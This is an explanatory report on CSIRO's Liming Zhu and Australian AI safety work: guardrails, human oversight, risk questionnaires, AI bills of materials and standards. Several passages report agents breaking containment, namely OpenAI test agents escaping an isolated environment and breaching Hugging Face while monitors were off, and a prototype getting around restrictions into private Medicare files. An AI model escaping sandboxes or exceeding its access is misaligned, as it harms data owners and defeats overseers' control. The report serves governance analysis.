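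Better models also misbehave less. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests of customer-service agents, replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a security or safety requirement from 52 to 20 per cent. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two later models.

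The surroundings can matter just as much. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test could fall more than 100-fold when it ran them with ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software. These results come from different tests, so they don't show whether the model or its surroundings matters more, but they support Zhu's position of working on both. His approach is much less useful against someone who deliberately removes the safeguards.

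It also has to explain why a system barrier failed in the OpenAI incident. The company had tested and validated the isolated environment, but the agents combined previously unknown flaws to escape it. Defenders of layering can reply that other layers were missing. OpenAI had not applied its usual product safeguards to these evaluations, and the monitors that read the agents' reasoning were not running. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had improved its monitoring with knowledge of the incident, so the estimate may be too optimistic.

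More alerts might not have been enough. One OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in July did not realise how extensive the problem was. Zhu calls his approach "sociotechnical" because it includes people and organisations, and in this case they failed along with the software.

### What a guardrail can enforce

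Some requirements suit fixed rules much better than others. Ray uses the example of an assistant that sends email and makes payments. Software can keep a running total and refuse any transfer that would exceed a daily cap. It can also stop all messages once the user withdraws permission. A ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients is harder to enforce, because it requires judging whether a message contains personal information, and that judgment will sometimes be wrong. A check that runs before each payment cannot guarantee that a confirmation will eventually follow, because it cannot reverse the payment if none does.

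Across three tests of specialised agents, Hong and colleagues estimated that fixed rules could enforce 74 per cent of the security and safety requirements, and that 95 per cent of those needed only simple, lightweight checks. The rules did not make the agents less useful, and often helped them complete tasks. These results are encouraging for Zhu's engineering approach, but about a quarter of the requirements still depend on judgement, even for specialised agents.

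General-purpose agents may be harder to constrain. The same researchers reviewed 80 sets of agent safety tests and found that 85 per cent did not state verifiable requirements. The 2021 CSIRO interviewees had often lacked such requirements too.

### Human oversight

Developers often hand the remaining judgements to a person. In an August 2025 presentation, *Innovation in Automated and AI-Driven Decision Making* (Zhu, 2025), Zhu disputed that this guarantees better decisions. People may rely on an AI's advice too much, or reject it when it is right. A review may be formally required although nobody has checked whether it catches errors, and the person named as accountable may have no real control. He also warned that some organisations want a human "liability sponge" to absorb the blame.

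Zhu instead proposed evaluating the oversight itself and using it selectively. Engineers build safeguards into the design, guardrails monitor an agent's goals and reasoning while it runs, and people audit chosen cases. He also proposed that humans and AI score tenders or grant applications independently. This helps with the shared blind spots described above, because an assessor who sees the AI's score first may copy its error. Zhu said his team had applied related methods in major commercial projects, but the presentation includes no results.

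Other researchers share his doubts about having a person approve everything. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), people who must approve each decision start to rubber-stamp them as the number of decisions grows. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing automation also erodes the abilities that oversight needs, so people are least prepared for the rare cases where those abilities matter most.

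Selective review reduces the number of approval requests, but someone must still decide which actions need review. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the right number of requests as an unresolved problem, because people approve mechanically when there are too many, and when there are too few, a request may come only after an irreversible step. The wording of a request also matters. A gym user asked to approve "move up the waitlist" would probably agree at once, while "cancel another member's reservation" would give them a reason to refuse.

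### Personal data and copyright

Erasing personal data is a useful test of the system view because guardrails added at the end cannot fully solve the problem. European law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased. A company can delete a record from its database, but a model trained on that record may still reflect it. The farmers in CSIRO's crop-yield project faced this problem on a small scale when they withdrew their data and the model did not immediately change.

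Zhu's colleagues examined the problem from technical and legal perspectives in *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023). Zhu was not an author of that paper, but he co-wrote *Privacy and Copyright Protection in Generative AI* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2023), which follows data from collection through training to the reuse of a model's outputs. Zhang and colleagues explain that removing data from a trained model often means retraining it completely. "Machine unlearning", which tries to remove the influence of particular data without starting again, had not proved effective for large models. Output filters were unreliable, and users could bypass some with simple tricks.

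Copyright raises similar difficulties. A model may produce something close to a work it was trained on, and even a licensed work may require a credit that the model cannot reliably give. If another developer then trains a new model on that output, the problem spreads to a model that the original company does not control.

Protection has to start before training, with records of where data came from and what its owners agreed to, and continue through monitoring after release. Deletion can make a model less accurate or less fair, so developers need to check the system again afterwards. This supports a lifecycle approach, but Zhang and colleagues mostly call for research and do not supply a working solution. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) still described unlearning as largely unexplored, and warned that developers could not add the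 methods under discussion to existing systems without redesigning those systems.

### Who should control the supervisor

Zhu ends his 2026 article by suggesting that organisations and countries may need to govern supervisory AI themselves instead of leaving it to an overseas provider. His practical reason is the Hugging Face incident. When the company tried to use leading AI models to analyse the attack, the models' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. An organisation that controlled its own safeguards could have changed them to allow the requests.

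The case for such control is reasonable, but the article does not explain how a country without leading AI companies would obtain a capable supervisor or the access needed to monitor foreign models. CSIRO is working with the Australian AI Safety Institute on part of the wider problem, so it has an institutional interest in the answer. National control would not make the supervisor independent in the engineering sense. If Australia built it on the same foreign foundation model as the agents it supervised, they could share a blind spot.

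## Risk assessment tools and AI standards in Australia

Zhu and his colleagues have also developed ways for customers, investors and regulators to check whether these safeguards work, so that they don't have to rely on the company's own claims. Most of these methods follow the eight AI Ethics Principles.

AI risk assessments use four kinds of tool. A question is a request for a fact about a project, such as who is responsible for a loan model's mistakes. A metric expresses the answer as a value that outsiders can compare between companies or years. A record, such as a job description or a log, is the evidence for the answer. A standard is a set of practices published for many organisations, so that they answer similar questions and keep similar records.

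### Gaps in existing risk questionnaires

*Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (2023), which Zhu co-wrote with Xia, Lu and colleagues, mapped 16 frameworks for assessing AI risk. Nine came from government agencies and the rest from companies and non-profits. Thirteen set out a procedure, all relying on some form of questionnaire.

The main weakness was that the answers depended on the assessor's own judgement. The questions also tended to stand alone, so a manager might confirm that the team deals with bias without any link to the test that would prove it. Only one framework, from the Dutch government, clearly specified who should answer at each stage, and only three covered the people who buy AI systems.

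The frameworks also gave more help with finding risks than with reducing them. Five of them clearly specified ways to reduce risk, and four offered none. Only two covered risks that remain after a safeguard is in place or that the safeguard creates, and they did so briefly. The drawbacks of the AI mode switcher are an example of such risks.

Xia and colleagues compared the frameworks' contents but did not follow any project that used them, so they could identify omissions but not show how much harm those omissions caused.

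### The Responsible AI Question Bank

Zhu and several of the same colleagues then built a larger questionnaire, described in *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024). They took 382 questions from five of the frameworks and merged those that overlapped. After running trials and adding questions from the European Union's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, they had 245 questions.

The questions have three levels, so that the answer to a general question rests on answers to more detailed ones. For explainability, for example, an executive says whether all users can understand the system's results, a manager says whether the team designed the system to be interpretable from the start, and a developer says whether the team tried the simplest suitable model.

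Accountability has 57 questions and contestability has four, but these counts are a poor measure of importance because they depend on the sources. ISO/IEC 42001 alone contributed 22 questions on management, which the researchers placed under accountability, while only two of their sources had questions on contestability.

In 2023 the researchers tried an early version on eight projects at an Australian national research organisation. They interviewed each team for an hour and a half, asking three to five questions about each principle, and returned some months later with more detailed questions. Accountability had the most medium and high risks, mainly because teams had not documented who was responsible for what and could not trace their work. The leader of a drug discovery project realised that agreements with universities might affect who owned the chemical formulas stored there.

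The questions can reveal a risk that a team has missed, but the trial had no comparison, so it is unknown whether they do this better than an experienced assessor would without them. Contestability was rated low risk, but the projects were at an early stage and the question bank has few questions about it. The project leaders were also researchers who could answer at all three levels, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true in a commercial company. Some participants found the number of questions excessive, so the researchers matched each question to a stage of development.

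They also warn that yes/no questions can encourage a "checkbox mentality" and want evidence behind each answer. Their own example of a compliance check shows this danger, because it gives one point for each of 21 requirements drawn from the EU's AI Act and lets the user choose the score below which a system counts as non-compliant. A system with 20 points could be "partially compliant" whether the missing requirement was adequate user instructions or a way for a person to stop the system.

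### Following accountability from question to record

In *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) reviewed 40 academic sources and 24 from governments, companies and other bodies, looking for better evidence of accountability. They divided accountability into three parts: responsibility (who answers for the system), auditability (whether others can examine what happened) and redressability (how the organisation puts things right).

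Under these headings, Xia and colleagues list 11 "process metrics", such as defining roles, logging the system's operation and responding to incidents. They link each to "product metrics", which are mostly the documents and system features that a process should produce. Most of the process metrics have yes/no answers, so they are closer to questions than to measurements. Xia and colleagues acknowledge this, and had not yet tested the catalogue with users.

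The group's later work for investors added some metrics. One question is whether a company has clearly defined its AI roles and responsibilities. The metric is the percentage it has defined, and the supporting records are the job descriptions, contracts and procedure manuals that name the people responsible.

Suppose the bank with the loan software lists ten duties and has assigned nine of them, which gives it a score of 90 per cent. An outsider reading the records might find that the unassigned duty is answering complaints from rejected applicants, which matters a lot to those applicants. The bank also decides which duties to list, so it could reach 100 per cent by leaving that one out. And the person named in a job description may have no power to switch the software off.

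Another metric is the number of AI incidents a company reports externally. A zero could mean that there were no incidents, that nobody noticed them, or that the company did not report them. An auditor would have to compare the figure with the system's logs.

### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a structured record of the models, data and software components that make up an AI system, and where they came from. It extends the software bill of materials, which Lu and colleagues included in their pattern catalogue. They proposed that a software bill of materials list at least each component's name, version, supplier and dependencies, along with who wrote the entry and when. For AI systems, *Trust in Software Supply Chains*, a 2023 paper on sharing such records, adds models, the data used to train and test them, known risks, and restrictions on use, such as a ban on military applications.

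If researchers discovered that a foundation model leaked personal data, a bank with complete records could search them for every product that contains the model, instead of having to ask each supplier. But the records are only useful while they are current, and they can become outdated without the bank changing anything, because a supplier may update a model that the bank uses over the internet.

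Developers are therefore moving towards records that software can check automatically. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) describes this trend in a project at OWASP, a software security foundation, and in extensions to CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software bills of materials. Agents make this harder because they can choose tools while they run, so the question bank covers whether an agent registers external tools and other agents, and whether it verifies where they came from.

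Even a perfect bill of materials would not show that a system is safe. In the gym case described earlier, it could have listed the model and the booking tool, but it would not have shown that the gym's website failed to enforce its own restrictions.

### What investors can and cannot see

Investors have some power to make companies answer such questions. Many already score companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, and CSIRO worked with the fund manager Alphinity to add AI. Their report, *The intersection of Responsible AI and ESG* (2024), draws on interviews with 28 listed companies and a desk review of 25 more. Zhu co-wrote the accompanying paper, *Integrating ESG and AI* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024), but is not on the report's project team.

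An investor can use the framework in three steps:

1. Screen industries using 27 common uses of AI, such as credit scoring. The investor considers regulatory risk, effects on the environment and society, and how widely those effects spread.
2. Score a company on ten governance indicators, which cover board oversight, public commitments, implementation and metrics.
3. Examine high-risk companies with 42 questions on the eight principles. Each answer receives a score from 0 to 5, and each principle a rating from "unacceptable" to "strong".

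The first step rates the level of impact by counting how many of nine environmental and social topics a use of AI affects, whether for better or worse. A tool that slightly helped eight topics would therefore rate "high", while one that severely harmed a single topic would rate "low". The regulatory rating partly corrects this by treating credit scoring as high risk, but the impact level alone could mislead an investor.

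The interviews also showed that investors can learn little from published documents. Forty per cent of the companies had internal policies on responsible AI, but only 10 per cent shared them publicly. Many had not considered managing AI risk through their purchasing. The researchers repeatedly found companies that had a framework but little evidence that they used it.

Business as a whole probably does worse than these figures show. Thirty-four per cent of the companies invited declined an interview, and some gave their limited experience with AI as the reason. The researchers did not record the interviews, because the information was sensitive, so nobody else can check the notes against what was said. Alphinity and CSIRO also suggest that a strong ESG record indicates good AI management. That is plausible, but they did not compare companies' ESG records with their AI failures.

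Alphinity, a fund manager and one of the framework's developers, reports in *One Year On* that applying the framework led to discussions with companies it invests in. This is evidence that the framework has been used, but it does not establish that a company with a high score causes less harm.

### From the Expert Group to the 2025 guidance

In February 2024 the Australian Government announced an AI Expert Group to advise on testing, transparency and accountability, including options for mandatory rules in high-risk settings. The group's term was due to end on 30 June 2024. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *New artificial intelligence expert group* (2024) lists twelve members, including Bronwyn Fox, then CSIRO's chief scientist, and Toby Walsh, who held roles at Data61 and UNSW, but not Zhu.

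In September the government published two documents together. One proposed ten mandatory policy guardrails for high-risk AI. The department consulted the Expert Group on it, according to Gradient Institute's *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard* (2024); the institute's chief executive was a member. The other was the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), which contains ten voluntary policy guardrails. In brief, they ask an organisation to:

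1. set up and publish an accountability process, with an overall owner for its use of AI;
2. identify and reduce risks, and keep reassessing them;
3. protect its AI systems and manage the quality and origin of its data;
4. test models and systems, and monitor systems after release;
5. make sure that people can control a system or intervene;
6. tell users about AI-enabled decisions, interactions and content;
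7. let affected people challenge a system's use or results;
8. share information about data, models and systems with others in the supply chain;
9. keep records that allow third parties to assess compliance;
10. consult the people with a stake in the system, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness.

The first policy guardrail would require the bank to name an owner, and the ninth would require it to keep the proof, but the standard gives outsiders no right to see it. The standard's first nine guardrails closely match those in the mandatory proposal, but the tenth differs. The mandatory version called for conformity assessment, a formal check that a system meets the requirements. The voluntary version asks for consultation instead, although it encourages organisations to prepare for such checks.

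The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote the first edition of the standard mainly for organisations that deploy AI, because they make up most of the Australian businesses involved and had the greatest need for guidance. According to its *Introduction to the standard*, the department aligned each requirement with international or local standards, above all ISO/IEC 42001 and a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST. This should help companies that trade abroad. However, the department goes too far when it assures businesses on its website that if they comply with the standard, "they will also comply with international laws". Following a voluntary standard does not guarantee compliance with another country's legislation.

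According to CSIRO, Zhu contributed to the voluntary standard and to national guidance on AI assurance and on watermarking and labelling AI-generated content. CSIRO does not specify which parts he wrote or influenced. The standard shares several ideas with his research, including monitoring after release and attention to the supply chain, but these ideas are also common in the international frameworks, so the overlap does not show how much of the standard came from him.

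On 21 October 2025 the government published its *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which has six essential practices. The department says it updates and simplifies the voluntary standard. CSIRO does not list this guidance among Zhu's contributions.

The proposed mandatory rules did not become law, and the government's National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws. In November 2025, the government had announced the Australian AI Safety Institute to monitor and test advanced AI and advise on its risks. CSIRO works with the institute, but Zhu's CSIRO profile does not list a position for him there.

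### International standards

Much of the international work that Australia draws on comes from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. National standards bodies send experts to its working groups, which draft documents for member countries to vote on. The committee produced ISO/IEC 42001, and its working group on trustworthiness covers topics such as risk, bias, robustness and transparency.

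CSIRO credits Zhu with contributing to "ISO AI standards" but does not name a committee, working group or standard. His best-documented standards post was as chair of Standards Australia's blockchain committee, from 2016 to 2024. Aurélie Jacquet, a member of the Expert Group, chaired the national AI standards committee in early 2024.

### The Medicare incident and the turn to mandatory rules

On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory safeguards for AI companies operating in Australia. They include a duty to report AI security breaches, independent evaluation of frontier models (the most capable ones) and a new safety regulator, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The announcement was a policy statement and did not itself create any legal duty.

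It followed an incident in June, when an OpenAI prototype still in training was searching for information on a health statistics portal, got around restrictions and entered a section that held private files. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* identifies the portal as one for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not alert the government until September, when it wrote to a general email address that staff checked once a day.

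The voluntary standard suited this case poorly because its first edition was aimed mainly at organisations that deploy AI, while this agent belonged to a developer that had not released it. A duty to report could shorten the three-month delay if the law sets a deadline and the government gives companies a better place to send the warning. Independent evaluation might not have helped, because evaluators cannot prevent a breach during training if they see a model only when it is ready for release.

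Because the rules are voluntary, the department could move from ten policy guardrails to six practices in about a year without asking Parliament to amend any law, and a small business can adapt the advice to its own risks. But Alphinity and CSIRO's interviews suggest that many companies will not volunteer the information that outsiders need. A regulator with legal powers could require companies to provide it.

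Chetan Arora, a software engineering researcher at Monash University, called the announcement "a genuinely good first step" but only half the job. In comments released by the university and published in The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026), Arora argues that reporting reveals a breach only after it happens. The agent had a vague goal and no firm instruction to stop, so it improvised when it met a barrier.

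Arora wants every deployed agent to have a written boundary that sets out what it may do alone, what needs a person's approval and what it must never do. The agent should also stop and report as soon as a system denies it access. For particularly powerful agents, companies would have to justify beforehand why the task needs any autonomy, a requirement that resembles the "AI suitability assessment" in CSIRO's pattern catalogue.

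This would give a regulator something definite to compare with an agent's logs. Software outside the agent would have to enforce the boundary, since the OpenAI prototype had already bypassed restrictions. The rule would also have to cover agents in training, because a rule limited to deployed agents would not have covered the incident that prompted it.

Zhu's August 2026 article also favours limits on what agents can do, but it appeared before the announcement and does not endorse the new rules.

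Geoff Webb, another Monash researcher, would go further and make clear in law that those who create and deploy AI systems are responsible for what the systems do. An advantage of legal responsibility over a list of forbidden actions is that nobody has to predict how the agent will act. But a person harmed by an agent would still need reliable records to prove what it had done.
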